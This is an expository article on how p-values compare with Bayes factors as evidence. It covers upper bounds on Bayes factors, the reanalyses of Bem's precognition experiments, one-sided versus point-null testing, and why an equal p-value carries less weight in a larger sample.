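Researchers who plan a trial for 90% power assume a ratio of true effect to standard error of 3.2. In an earlier version of the analysis, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), van Zwet, Schwab and Senn estimated that the median ratio is only 0.84, ignoring its sign. The median power for the true effect is 13% in both versions, and van Zwet and colleagues estimate that 12% of trials reach 80% power. A separate reanalysis, *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025), puts that share between 10.1% and 11.4%. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn caution that low power for the true effect doesn't mean that researchers miscalculated their sample sizes. The researchers planned for effects that would matter to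 patients, and most treatments did less than hoped.

For a trial with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, the distribution implies the following:

- The estimate has the right sign with a probability of 95%.
- It is at least 56% too large in half of such trials, and at least 181% too large in a quarter of them.
- The 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only 90% of the time.
- An exact repetition of the trial would be significant in the same direction only 37% of the time.

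Estimates with a z of exactly 1.96 overstate the true effect by a median factor of about 1.7. If the small study were a typical trial, a true effect of about 0.16 would be more plausible than its estimate of 0.277.

These figures include no separate probability for an effect of exactly zero, a hypothesis that van Zwet and colleagues consider usually unreasonable for a trial. In *Understanding p-values* (2024), Andrew Gelman, a coauthor, describes the approach as a second valid interpretation of a p-value, which averages over an estimated population of effects instead of assuming the null. The same distribution can also serve as the effect prior in a test against exactly zero, where it gives a BF10 of 1.8 at z = 1.96.

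A new trial may not resemble the 23,551 old ones, and van Zwet and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that Bayesians and their opponents might both reject the comparison. The choice of past trials affects how much to shrink an estimate, but it hardly affects the Bayes factor at this p-value. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applied a similar method to 178 late-stage, placebo-controlled trials from the same database and found much larger signal-to-noise ratios. It recommends dividing a just-significant estimate from such a trial by 1.15, whereas the distribution for all the trials implies dividing by about 1.6. The late-stage trials still give the same Bayes factor of 1.8.

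Here are the Bayes factors for the two studies in the running example under each type of prior, with an expected effect of 0.2 for the theory-based one:

| Effect prior | BF10, n = 50 | BF10, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Default Cauchy, scale 0.707 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Unit-information, spread 1 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Half bell curve, spread 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.93 |
| Distribution from Cochrane trials | 1.8 | 1.8 |

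For the small study, the Bayes factor favours an effect under some priors and no effect under others, but the evidence isn't strong under any of them. The Bayes factors for the large study vary much more. The Cochrane prior gives both studies the same value because it describes effects relative to the standard error, which implies that true effects in a study of 5,000 people are typically a tenth as large as in a study of 50. This makes some sense across a whole database, since researchers run large trials when they expect small effects, but none if both studies test the same claim, because enrolling more people doesn't shrink the true effect.

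### The dispute over Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, which he interpreted as evidence that people can sense future events. In the first, 100 participants guessed which side of a screen a picture would later appear on. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (z of about 2.5, p = 0.01). Bem reported significant results in eight of the nine experiments, using one-sided tests.

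In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) recalculated the evidence using Jeffreys's Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, saying they didn't feel qualified to make more specific assumptions about the size of psychic effects. Of the ten tests, one favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1, three favoured H0 by more than 3 to 1, and six were close to uninformative.

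Bem and two statisticians, Utts and Johnson, replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, objecting to this H1 but not to Bayes factors themselves. Its Cauchy prior gives a 57% probability to effects of 0.8 or more and 6% to effects above 10. They argued that if psychic effects were that large, nobody would be debating whether they exist. They put typical effects in psychology at 0.2 to 0.3, citing a survey of 25,000 studies with an average of 0.21. That average is a correlation, equivalent to about 0.43 standard deviations, which is still far below 0.8. Their own prior was a bell curve centred on zero, with a 90% probability that the effect is no larger than 0.5, which means a spread of about 0.3.

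| Experiment | Two-sided p-value | BF10, Cauchy prior | BF10, narrower bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine multiplied | | 0.632 | 13,669 |

In a typical experiment the narrower prior makes the Bayes factor only about three times larger, but over nine experiments these differences multiply, turning slight evidence against precognition into overwhelming evidence for it. The prior's width matters more than its shape. When Bem and colleagues used a Cauchy prior narrow enough to meet the same 90% condition, the combined Bayes factor was 1,964.

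All of this comes from the effect prior, which is separate from the prior odds. Wagenmakers and colleagues pointed out that casinos still make a profit and that nobody knows of a mechanism by which the future could influence the brain. To illustrate how sceptical one might reasonably be, they gave precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, which plays no role in their Bayes factors. Multiplying it by 13,669 gives about 10⁻¹⁶, so a reader this sceptical can accept Bem's preferred effect prior and still be practically certain that precognition doesn't exist. A reader who starts at 50% ends up at 39% with the first effect prior and above 99.99% with Bem's.

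Bem and colleagues objected that a sceptic with low enough prior odds can remain unconvinced by any realistic amount of data. They calculated that, with a one-sided version of their prior, a reader would have to start with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or lower that the effect exists to remain about 95% sure that it doesn't. But according to Wagenmakers and colleagues, if about 2,000 people performed as well as those in the first experiment, the Bayes factor would be around 10²⁴, enough to convince even their imaginary sceptic.

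Multiplying the nine Bayes factors also assumes that, under H1, each experiment has its own true effect, drawn separately from the prior. This penalizes H1 nine times for its spread-out predictions, whereas assuming a single true effect shared by all the experiments would penalize it only once. Under that shared-effect assumption, Bem's combined z of 6.66, with about 1,000 participants, would give a Bayes factor above 100 million in favor of H1, even with a prior spread of 1.

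A third reanalysis, also from 2011, did assume a shared effect but was stricter about which results to include. It separated the experiments by type of picture or word, added null results that Bem had left out of his overall tally, and dropped three experiments in which the expected direction of an effect was unclear. With a one-sided Cauchy prior, the Bayes factor was about 40 for emotional but non-erotic material, 3.2 for neutral material and 1.6 for erotic pictures. A factor of 40 would change odds of a million to one against precognition to 25,000 to one against. The choice of data affected the total at least as much as the effect prior did.

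Later experiments did not reproduce Bem's results. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) repeated the two experiments in which people had seemed to remember words better if they practised them after the memory test. Their seven replications, reported in *Correcting the Past*, had 3,289 participants and found no such advantage. The average effect across all known replications of those two experiments was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* reports a replication of the picture-guessing experiment in several laboratories, with unusually strict safeguards against error and selective reporting. The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses and were right 49.89% of the time, according to *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*.

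The replications support the sceptics' conclusion, though a prior with a 57% chance of effects above 0.8 is still not sensible. Bem and colleagues had the better argument about which effect sizes to expect, but the problem was more likely in the data. Wagenmakers and colleagues had noted that the first experiment also tested neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and that Bem could have told a different story if one of those had produced the significant result. Choosing the most favourable results pushes the average effect away from zero even if nobody can sense the future. This could inflate the Bayes factor of 13,669, which only compares a zero average with a nonzero one.

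## The strongest evidence a p-value can provide

The small study's Bayes factor has ranged from 0.01 to almost 4, depending on the effect prior, and a critic can object that each choice of prior is debatable. One way to address this objection is to calculate an upper bound, the largest BF10 that any effect prior in a whole class can produce from the same data. If the bound is low, the evidence for an effect is weak under every prior in the class. A high bound is much less informative, because the Bayes factor under a sensible prior may be far below it.

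### From the best single effect to the best bell curve

The widest possible class contains every effect prior. Since a Bayes factor averages over single effect sizes, it can't exceed the value for the best of them, so the most favourable prior puts all its weight on one effect. For a single effect δ, BF10 is exp(z√n × δ − nδ²/2). This is largest when δ = z/√n, which is the observed effect itself: 0.277 in the small study and 0.028 in the large one. Inserting that value gives

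**largest BF10 under any effect prior = exp(z²/2)**

For z = 1.96 this is 6.8. The sample size has cancelled out, so the bound is the same for both studies.

A researcher could choose this prior only after seeing the result, because choosing it beforehand would mean predicting the result exactly. Even with this prior, the Bayes factor lowers the probability of the null hypothesis only from 50% to 13%. Lowering it to 5% would require a much larger Bayes factor, 19.

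*Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) narrowed the class of priors. If the prior must treat positive and negative effects alike, the best choice puts half its weight on the observed effect and half on its mirror image. The data are so improbable under the mirror image that this half contributes almost nothing, and the bound falls to 3.4. If the prior also can't make larger effects more probable than smaller ones, the best choice is flat between two limits (−0.39 and 0.39 in the small study), and the bound is 2.4.

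The narrowest class contains only bell curves centred on zero. The Bayes factor for such a prior peaks when nτ² = z² − 1, as shown earlier. At that spread the penalty for wide predictions is 1/z and the reward for fit is exp((z² − 1)/2), so for any z above 1

**largest BF10 under a zero-centred bell curve = exp((z² − 1)/2) / z**

For z = 1.96, this bound is 2.1. The table gives the bounds for four p-values. The last column converts the bound for p = 0.05 into the lowest possible probability of H0, assuming even prior odds.

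| Effect prior | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.001 | Lowest probability of H0 at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (best single effect) | 6.8 | 27.6 | 51 | 224 | 13% |
| Symmetric around zero | 3.4 | 13.8 | 26 | 112 | 23% |
| Symmetric with a single peak at zero | 2.4 | 8.1 | 14 | 55 | 29% |
| Bell curve centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 | 11 | 41 | 32% |
| Sellke–Bayarri–Berger formula | 2.5 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 53 | 29% |

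The bound for bell curves also applies to any mixture of them, because the Bayes factor for a mixture is an average of the Bayes factors for its parts. A Cauchy curve and the distribution estimated from the Cochrane trials are both such mixtures, so neither can give a Bayes factor above 2.1 at z = 1.96, whatever its scale. The Bayes factor of 1.8 from the Cochrane distribution was therefore close to the maximum.

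Most of these results are older than Berger and Sellke's paper. Pratt (1987), in *Comment*, credits them to a 1963 article by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who concluded that a z of 2 or 3 seldom justifies much new confidence in the alternative. Berger and Sellke proposed a revised rule of thumb, in which a z of 1 is no evidence against the null, 2 is mild evidence and 3 is significant evidence. At p = 0.005 even the bell-curve bound exceeds 10, which is one reason some statisticians want to move the cut-off for significance to that level.

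### A bound that uses only the p-value

The last row of the table comes from a formula in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001). The formula doesn't use effect sizes. *On the Interpretation of P-Values* (Sellke, 2017) derives it by treating the p-value itself as the data. Under H0, the distribution of p-values is a flat line with a height of 1. Under H1, small p-values are more common than large ones, so the curve is high on the left and slopes downwards. BF10 is the ratio of the H1 height to the H0 height at the observed p-value. Since the H0 height is always 1, BF10 equals the height of the H1 curve there.

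A simple family of curves with this shape has the height ζp^(ζ−1), where ζ (zeta) is between 0 and 1. When ζ is 1 the curve is flat, and smaller values pile up more of the p-values near zero. To find the highest curve at a given p, take the logarithm of the height, ln ζ + (ζ − 1) ln p, and set its slope with respect to ζ to zero. This gives ζ = 1/ln(1/p), and the height at that value is

**largest BF10 = 1/(−e × p × ln p)**

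for any p below 1/e, or about 0.37. For p = 0.05, ζ is 0.33 and the bound is 2.5. Under that curve a study has a 37% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. If H1 made tiny p-values much more common than this, a p-value of exactly 0.05 would be a disappointing result for H1, and the Bayes factor would be lower.

The formula can be a true upper bound even when the real distribution of p-values under H1 is outside this family. Suppose a p-value is known to be below some number c. Under H0, the chance that it is also below c/10 is always 10%. The bound holds if, under H1, that chance never falls as c gets smaller (technically, if ln(1/p) has a decreasing hazard rate). This is plausible when H1 allows a range of effects, since a very small p-value suggests a large true effect, which makes an even smaller p-value likely. Sellke shows that the condition holds for bell curves centred on zero. It fails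 when H1 allows only one effect size, which is why the best single effect can give a Bayes factor of 6.8 when the formula gives 2.5.

Sellke concedes that readers may not find the derivation completely convincing, and he relies more on numerical comparisons. In the two-sided z-test, the formula's value is always above the bound for bell-curve priors. It is very close to the bound for symmetric single-peaked priors, though slightly below that bound for small p-values. He also suggests three-quarters of the formula's value as a rough estimate of the Bayes factor itself when the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.001 and the prior on the effect gives a typical p-value between 0.05 and 0.01. For p = 0.05, this estimate is 1.8.

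The formula could give too low a value for hypotheses that have already survived some screening. If researchers run a formal test only after promising preliminary results, many ideas with little or no effect have already dropped out. The remaining true effects may cluster a standard error or two above zero, where they predict a z of 1.96 unusually well. Sellke and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, because their formula is based on the case least favourable to the null and is therefore biased against it. They recommend a full Bayes factor whenever a researcher can specify an alternative, and would use the formula mainly to check whether a model fits when they have no particular alternative in mind.

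### The same bound as a count of studies

Readers can also understand the bounds without treating probabilities as degrees of belief. Sellke and colleagues imagine a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs have a negligible effect, whatever the effects of the other drugs, and the share is typically close to 50%. For p-values close to 0.01, the share is at least 7% and typically close to 15%.

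P-values near 0.05 aren't especially common when a drug works. About 1% of trials of ineffective drugs have a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. If every effective drug has a true effect of two standard errors, 3.7% of their trials fall in that interval, which is about the highest share possible. If the true effect is half a standard error, the share is only slightly above 1%. If it is four standard errors, the share is about 0.5%, because most p-values are then far smaller. A p-value in this interval therefore favours an effective drug by at most 3.7 to 1, and would favour an ineffective one if the true effects of effective drugs were large enough.

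Berger and Sellke quote a similar rule that Jeffreys reported from astronomy. Astronomers had long known that differences of up to two standard errors usually disappear with more or better observations, while differences of three or more usually persist.

### Small samples have a higher bound

So far the standard deviation has been known. In practice researchers usually estimate it from the same data and use a t-test, which allows for the error in that estimate. Sellke derives the bound for this case too, for a bell-shaped prior on the effect measured in standard deviations. With n observations, k = n − 1 and a test statistic t of at least 1, it is

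largest BF10 = [(k + t²)/(k + 1)]^((k+1)/2) / t

Unlike the earlier bounds, this one depends on the sample size even when the p-value is fixed:

| Observations | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 140 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 69 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 41 |

In a 2016 article on p-values and sample size, Leonhard Held and Manuela Ott found the same pattern for a broader family of models. The maximum evidence an exact p-value can provide rises as the sample shrinks. This happens because the H0 curve for t has fatter tails in a small sample, so the area that makes up the p-value is spread over a wider range of results. The curve is therefore lower at the observed result, which raises the Bayes factor against H0.

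The difference is large for a study with four observations and small for one with 50. If the two studies in the running example had estimated their standard deviations, their bounds would be 2.2 and 2.1. The maximum is also a poor guide to how much evidence each study provides, because they reach it under different priors. The small study reaches it with a prior spread of 0.24 and the large one with a spread of 0.024, so no single bell-curve prior maximizes both Bayes factors.

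### Published t-tests

In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology* (2011), Ruud Wetzels and colleagues computed Bayes factors for 855 t-tests from published psychology papers, using a default Cauchy prior. The p-values and Bayes factors almost always agreed about which hypothesis the data favoured, but often disagreed about how strongly. Of the results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, 70% gave only "anecdotal" evidence, meaning the Bayes factor favoured neither hypothesis by more than 3 to 1.

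A default prior that allows for very large effects makes such results look weaker, as the dispute about Bem's experiments showed, so some of the 70% could be due to the choice of prior. But rescaling the default would not have lifted most of those results out of the weakest class. In all but small samples, the bell-curve bound stays below 3 for every p-value above about 0.03, and it applies to a Cauchy curve of any scale. A prior that predicted the direction of the effect could have lifted them out, because it can give up to twice the Bayes factor.

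### Do p-values overstate the evidence?

Berger and Sellke concluded that p-values can be "highly misleading measures of the evidence" against a null hypothesis. They reasoned that people test hypotheses to learn whether they are true, so evidence must compare how well the hypotheses predicted the data. They defined the null as an effect of zero, or too close to zero to matter, and gave it a prior probability of one half. They also required the prior distribution for the effect to be symmetric, with large effects no more probable than small ones, since anything else would favour particular alternatives in advance. On these premises, a p-value of 0.05 leaves the null with a probability of at least 29%.

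Berger and Sellke also calculated how probable the null would have to be beforehand for p = 0.05 to leave it with a probability of 5%. Its prior probability would have to be only 15% with the most favourable symmetric effect prior, and 10% with the most favourable bell curve. They thought that nobody would accept such a bias if a researcher stated it openly, yet a researcher who rejects the null at p = 0.05 "by standard practice" doesn't appear biased.

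Critics have challenged every one of these premises. The most productive challenge concerned the null hypothesis itself.

### Testing for a direction instead of an exact zero

In the same journal issue, Casella and Roger Berger (1987, not the James Berger who wrote with Sellke) argued in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* that experimenters usually want to show that a new treatment is better, not merely different. The natural null hypothesis is then that the effect is zero or negative, and the alternative is that it is positive. The matching p-value is one-sided, which for z = 1.96 is 0.025.

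In this test the prior can be a smooth curve with half its probability below zero and half above, and it needs no lump of probability at exactly zero. Casella and Berger proved that, for symmetric single-peaked priors and a normal estimate like the one in the running example, the lower bound on the posterior probability of the null is exactly the one-sided p-value. The probability approaches this bound as the prior gets wider.

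The table shows the results for the small study under both versions of the null, with bell-shaped priors centred on zero. The point-null version puts half the prior probability on an effect of exactly zero.

| Prior spread (τ) | Probability that the effect is zero or negative (no lump at zero) | Probability that the effect is exactly zero (50% lump at zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 39% |
| 0.24 | 4.6% | 32% |
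| 0.5 | 3.0% | 38% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 52% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 91% |

Once the spread is a few times the standard error of 0.14, the middle column barely changes and stays very close to the p-value of 0.025. A wider prior dilutes the predictions of positive and negative effects equally, so the ratio between them hardly changes. In the last column, it dilutes only the predictions of H1, because the lump at zero stays where it is.

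Pratt pointed out in 1965 that in ordinary problems with a reasonably large sample, the one-sided p-value is usually close to the probability of a one-sided null. He later considered this more important than the theorem, noting that a lower bound alone doesn't guarantee that the actual probability is close to it. Half of the two-sided p-value is therefore roughly the probability that the true effect has the opposite sign to the estimate, provided the prior is fairly vague and has no lump of probability at zero.

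The disagreement between p-values and Bayesian probabilities here comes from placing a lump of prior probability on an effect of exactly zero, and switching to a one-sided p-value isn't enough to remove the disagreement. Casella and Berger give the example of testing zero effect against a positive one, with z = 1.645 and a one-sided p-value of 0.05. If the null has a 50% probability before the data, it still has at least a 21% probability afterward. They doubted that such a lump is impartial. James Berger later agreed that the disagreement arises mainly for precise hypotheses and that the two approaches often give similar numbers in one-sided tests.

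Whether the lump of probability at zero is reasonable depends on the subject. Few people would take seriously the idea that a medical treatment has exactly zero effect. Berger and Sellke answer that the point approximates a narrow interval around zero, and Sellke and colleagues say that the approximation works if the interval extends less than a quarter of a standard error in each direction. In the small study that limit is 0.035 standard deviations, so a claim that the effect is smaller than that is close enough to a point null. In the large study the limit is 0.0035, and few researchers would have so narrow a claim in mind. A large probability at or very near zero makes sense for precognition or a drug aimed at the wrong molecule, but often not for a comparison of two active treatments.

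The choice of one half as the null's prior probability matters less than it seems, because the prior doesn't enter the Bayes factor. The bounds in the first table hold whether someone starts at 10% or 90%. Berger and Sellke defended one half by asking who would be convinced by a study that gave the null a 10% chance at the start and rejected it after its probability fell to 5%. A critic can reply that scientists should use the probability they find plausible, whether or not the result is impressive.

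Casella and Berger's result is also a problem for defenders of the p-value. Suppose p = 0.05 is close to the right probability when the question is about an effect's direction, but many times too small when the question is whether the effect exists. Readers then can't interpret it until they know which question the researchers were asking, and a two-sided p-value of 0.05 in a results table looks the same in both cases.

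### Effects with an expected direction or size

Requiring a symmetric effect prior is harder to defend as a general rule. Someone testing a painkiller has good reason to think it is more likely to reduce pain than to increase it. If the prior is instead half a bell curve, covering only effects in the expected direction, the bound at z = 1.96 rises from 2.1 to 4.0. The formula of Sellke and colleagues also gives 4.0 for the one-sided p-value of 0.025.

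Researchers sometimes also test a particular effect size. If H1 says the effect is exactly the size that the study was planned to detect with 90% power, the expected z is 3.24. An observed z of 1.96 then gives a Bayes factor of only 3.0, because it is well below the expected value. With 80% power, the expected z is 2.80 and the same result gives a Bayes factor of 4.8. The Bayes factor reaches its maximum of 6.8 only if the planned power was 50%.

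Dropping symmetry therefore roughly doubles or triples the bound, but doesn't bring it near 19. Pratt adds, in support of Berger and Sellke, that the most favourable priors all depend on the data. The opinions people actually hold before seeing the data will often be far from these priors, so the actual probability of the null may be much higher than the lower bound.

### Other ideas of what a p-value measures

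The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the measure of evidence that Berger and Sellke used. She argues that a p-value was never meant to be the probability of the null, so a gap between the two could be as much a reason to doubt the probability as to doubt the p-value. In her view, a result is good evidence for a claim if the test would probably have given a result less favorable to the claim had the claim been false. In the small study, a true effect of 0.07 would produce an estimate below the observed 0.277 about 93% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the effect is larger than 0.07. It is poor evidence that the effect is larger than 0.277, because a true effect of that size would give a smaller estimate half the time.

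This shows which effect sizes a study has ruled out, and it needs no prior. But a claim can do well by this standard and still be very improbable. Five heads in a row would be rare with a fair coin, so they count as good evidence that the coin favours heads, even if the coin came from a handful of ordinary change. Mayo accepts this because she doesn't think a test should measure how believable a claim is. Many readers of p-values do want to know how believable a claim is, and the objection doesn't address that question.

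Greenland, who reads p-values as measures of compatibility, prefers the bits of surprise described earlier. The formula for this number, called the S-value, is

**S = −log₂ p**

where log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. From 4.3 bits for p = 0.05, the S-value rises to 6.6 for 0.01, 7.6 for 0.005 and 10.0 for 0.001. Each halving of the p-value adds one bit. The scale makes it easier to see which differences matter. A drop in the p-value from 0.06 to 0.01 adds 2.6 bits, while a drop of the same size from 0.95 to 0.90 adds less than 0.1.

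S-values can also measure the evidence against effects other than zero. Both studies have 4.3 bits against zero, but against a true effect of 0.2, the small study has less than one bit (p = 0.58) and the large study has more than 100. Readers would learn much more from several such values than from a single test of zero.

A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 4.3 bits of surprise, but the largest possible Bayes factor, 6.8, is only 2.8 bits on the same scale, so the result can't favour any alternative over H0 by more than that. The remaining surprise doesn't count in favour of any particular effect. Berger and Sellke's criticism doesn't apply to the S-value, because it isn't a measure of support for a rival hypothesis, but for the same reason it can't show how far the odds should shift.

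The pharmacologist Michael Lew accepts that evidence is comparative but still defends the p-value. In *To P or not to P* (2013), he argues that a p-value, together with the sample size and the type of test, identifies a likelihood function, a curve showing how well each possible effect size predicts the result. He demonstrated this by simulating a million t-tests with 10 observations per group and true differences of up to four standard deviations in either direction. Among the tests with a p-value close to 0.01, plotting how often each true difference occurred produced the curve. A difference of 1.5 standard deviations predicted that p-value about 17 times as well as no difference did.

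Lew prefers one-sided p-values for this purpose because a two-sided p-value doesn't indicate the direction of the result, so on its own it produces a curve with two humps, one on each side of zero. He also argues that evidence has more than one dimension: the height of the curve shows how strongly the data favour an effect over zero, while its position and width show which effects they favour. In the running example, the two studies' curves are equally high, since both studies favour the best-supported effect over zero by 6.8 to 1, but the large study's curve is ten times narrower and peaks at 0.028 instead of 0.277.

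Lew argues that a p-value can only overstate the evidence if researchers misjudge what it means, and that experiments could test whether they do. That is reasonable, but his position gives up the idea that 0.05 itself measures the strength of the evidence. A researcher who looks up the likelihood function, as he recommends, will find that when p = 0.05, no effect size has more than 6.8 times the likelihood of zero effect. This is the first bound that Berger and Sellke reported.

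None of these objections overturns the bounds. They show that a p-value overstates the evidence when someone reads it as the strength of the case for an effect over no effect. To that reader, p = 0.05 looks like odds of 19 to 1, but the data can provide at most 6.8 to 1 and usually provide closer to 2 to 1. A researcher who was already sure that the effect wasn't zero, and only wanted to know its direction, could treat half the p-value as roughly the probability that the true effect is in the opposite direction from the estimate.

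## Why equal p-values weigh less in larger samples

Many researchers treat two results with the same p-value as equally strong evidence, whatever the sample sizes. The biostatistician Jerome Cornfield called this assumption the "α-postulate" in a 1966 paper and argued against it. *The next steps* (Etz, 2016) quotes his definition, which says that if tests reject several hypotheses at the same level, there are "equal amounts of evidence against them".

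Fisher wrote in 1934 that a correct p-value makes "full allowance for the size of the sample", so only its value should influence a reader's judgement. This is true in one sense, since the standard error already depends on the sample size and the false-alarm rate does not. Others thought a p-value's weight should still depend on sample size, but they disagreed about how. Rosenthal and Gaito found in 1963 that psychologists had more confidence in a given p-value when it came from a larger sample, and Richard Peto and colleagues took a similar view of clinical trials in 1976. The psychologist David Bakan and the statistician Dennis Lindley argued that the same p-value should carry less weight when it comes from a larger sample.

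Four hypothetical studies from a 1993 paper by Freeman illustrate Bakan and Lindley's view. In each study, patients try treatments A and B and say which they prefer. Pericchi and Pereira (2013) calculated the Bayes factors in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, using an H1 that allows any preference from 0 to 100%.

| Patients | Prefer A | Prefer B | Share preferring A | p-value | BF10 |
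|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 115 | 85 | 57.5% | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 2,000 | 1,046 | 954 | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,001,445 | 998,555 | 50.07% | 0.04 | 0.005 |

Freeman had reached similar conclusions by intuition. He considered the first study too small to be reliable and the last one evidence that the treatments are equivalent. Hardly anyone would see a meaningful preference for A in a split of 50.07% to 49.93% among two million patients, but the p-value is the same as for a split of 15 to 5.

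### The same p-value from a smaller effect

Fixing the p-value also fixes z, so the observed effect, z/√n, shrinks as the sample grows. If H1 assigns most of its probability to sizeable effects, such a small result is unlikely under H1, while a z of 1.96 is equally likely under H0 at every sample size.

The table shows this for the running example with a prior spread of 0.5. If H0 is true, 10 studies in 1,000 have a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, whatever their sample size. The third column gives the corresponding number if H1 is true.

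| n | Observed effect at p = 0.05 | Studies per 1,000 with p between 0.04 and 0.05 under H1 | BF10 at p = 0.05 | p-value needed for BF10 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 22 | 2.1 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 18 | 1.6 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 0.088 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |

With 5,000 observations, 93% of studies under this H1 would have a p-value below 0.001, compared with 37% of studies with 50 observations. If H1 is true, a p-value of exactly 0.05 is therefore unusually high in the large study but fairly ordinary in the small one. This argument requires the exact p-value. It doesn't apply if a reader knows only that the p-value was below 0.05, because in a large study it would probably be far below.

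As the sample grows, the weight of a fixed p-value first rises and then falls. With a single observation the Bayes factor is only 1.3, because the standard error is so large that H0 and H1 predict nearly the same results. It peaks at 2.1 at about 11 observations, where nτ² = z² − 1, and drops below 1 after about 166. Cornfield pointed out that for any fixed z, however large, the probability of H0 approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided that it was above zero to begin with.

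The sample size at which the Bayes factor peaks depends on the effect sizes assumed under H1. With a prior spread of 0.1, the peak comes at about 284 observations, and the Bayes factor at p = 0.05 is 1.5 for 50 observations, 2.0 for 500 and 0.92 for 5,000. Someone looking for small effects should therefore find p = 0.05 slightly more convincing from 500 observations than from 50. Equal p-values weigh less in larger samples only once a study is precise enough to detect the effects assumed under H1.

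As the sample grows from 50 to 5,000, the required p-value in the table's last column falls about tenfold, although the required z rises only from 2.28 to 3.06. *Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels* (2019) argues on similar grounds that researchers can keep the p-value but should stop using significance levels that ignore the sample size.

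The problem can arise even when H1 specifies a single effect size, as in an example from Pericchi and Pereira. Under H0 the true average is −1, under H1 it is +1, and the standard deviation is 3. A statistician plans for 20 observations and a one-sided test at the 5% level. This test rejects H0 if the sample average is above about 0.1, and fails to reject it about 9% of the time when H1 is true. The researchers then deliver 100 observations instead. Keeping the 5% level now means rejecting H0 whenever the sample average is above −0.51.

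Suppose the average is −0.5. The one-sided p-value is 0.048, so the test rejects −1 in favour of +1, even though the average is three times closer to −1. The Bayes factor favours H0 by about 67,000 to 1. With 20 observations, an average right at the cut-off favours H1 by 1.6 to 1. A borderline rejection is more misleading in the larger sample because the extra data have reduced only the rate of missed effects, now about one in four million, while the false alarm rate is still one in 20. To keep the original balance between the two errors, the statistician would have to lower the significance level to about 0.0003. If H1 covers many effect sizes, the level needs to fall much more slowly as the sample grows.

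### Jeffreys's approximation

In the 1930s Jeffreys found an approximation that makes the role of the sample size easy to see. Let d be the observed effect and SE its standard error. Under H0, the height of the curve at d is

1/(√(2π) × SE) × exp(−z²/2)

Under H1, the height is an average over the effect prior, and nearly all of it comes from true effects within a few standard errors of d. If the prior is almost flat over that narrow range, the average is simply the prior's own height at d, written g(d). Dividing the second height by the first gives

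**BF10 ≈ √(2π) × SE × g(d) × exp(z²/2)**

The p-value fixes the last factor, and the standard error is proportional to 1/√n. In a large sample, d is so close to zero that g(d) barely changes as n grows. The Bayes factor for a fixed p-value therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. With τ = 0.5, the approximation gives 0.19 for the large study, the same as the exact value, and 1.66 for the small one, compared with an exact value of 1.61.

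Jeffreys gave no formal justification for replacing the average with g(d), so Aust and colleagues supplied one. They approximate the prior near d as the sum of a constant, a slope and a curve. The slope has no effect because true effects slightly above and slightly below d get equal weight, so its contributions on the two sides cancel out. The first error comes from the curve and is proportional to the squared standard error, so the approximation works well if the estimate is precise or the prior is wide.

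The unit-information prior leads to an even simpler rule. If its centre is at the observed effect, its height there is 1/√(2π) in the running example, and the formula becomes BF10 ≈ exp(z²/2)/√n. For p-values between 0.10 and 0.01, exp(−z²/2) is between 2.6 and 3.6 times the p-value. Wagenmakers rounded this to 3 in 2022, which gives

**BF10 ≈ 1/(3p√n)** for p-values up to 0.10

For p = 0.05, this rule gives a Bayes factor of 0.94 with 50 observations and 0.094 with 5,000. The exact values for a unit-information prior centred on zero are 0.92 and 0.096. The rule is less accurate for very small p-values, and at p = 0.001 it overstates the evidence for an effect by about 50%. It also uses the data twice, once to centre the prior on the estimate and once to test for an effect, which exaggerates the evidence in small samples. With 10 observations and p = 0.005, Aust and colleagues get a Bayes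 factor of 16 from a prior centred on the estimate and 11 from one centred on zero.

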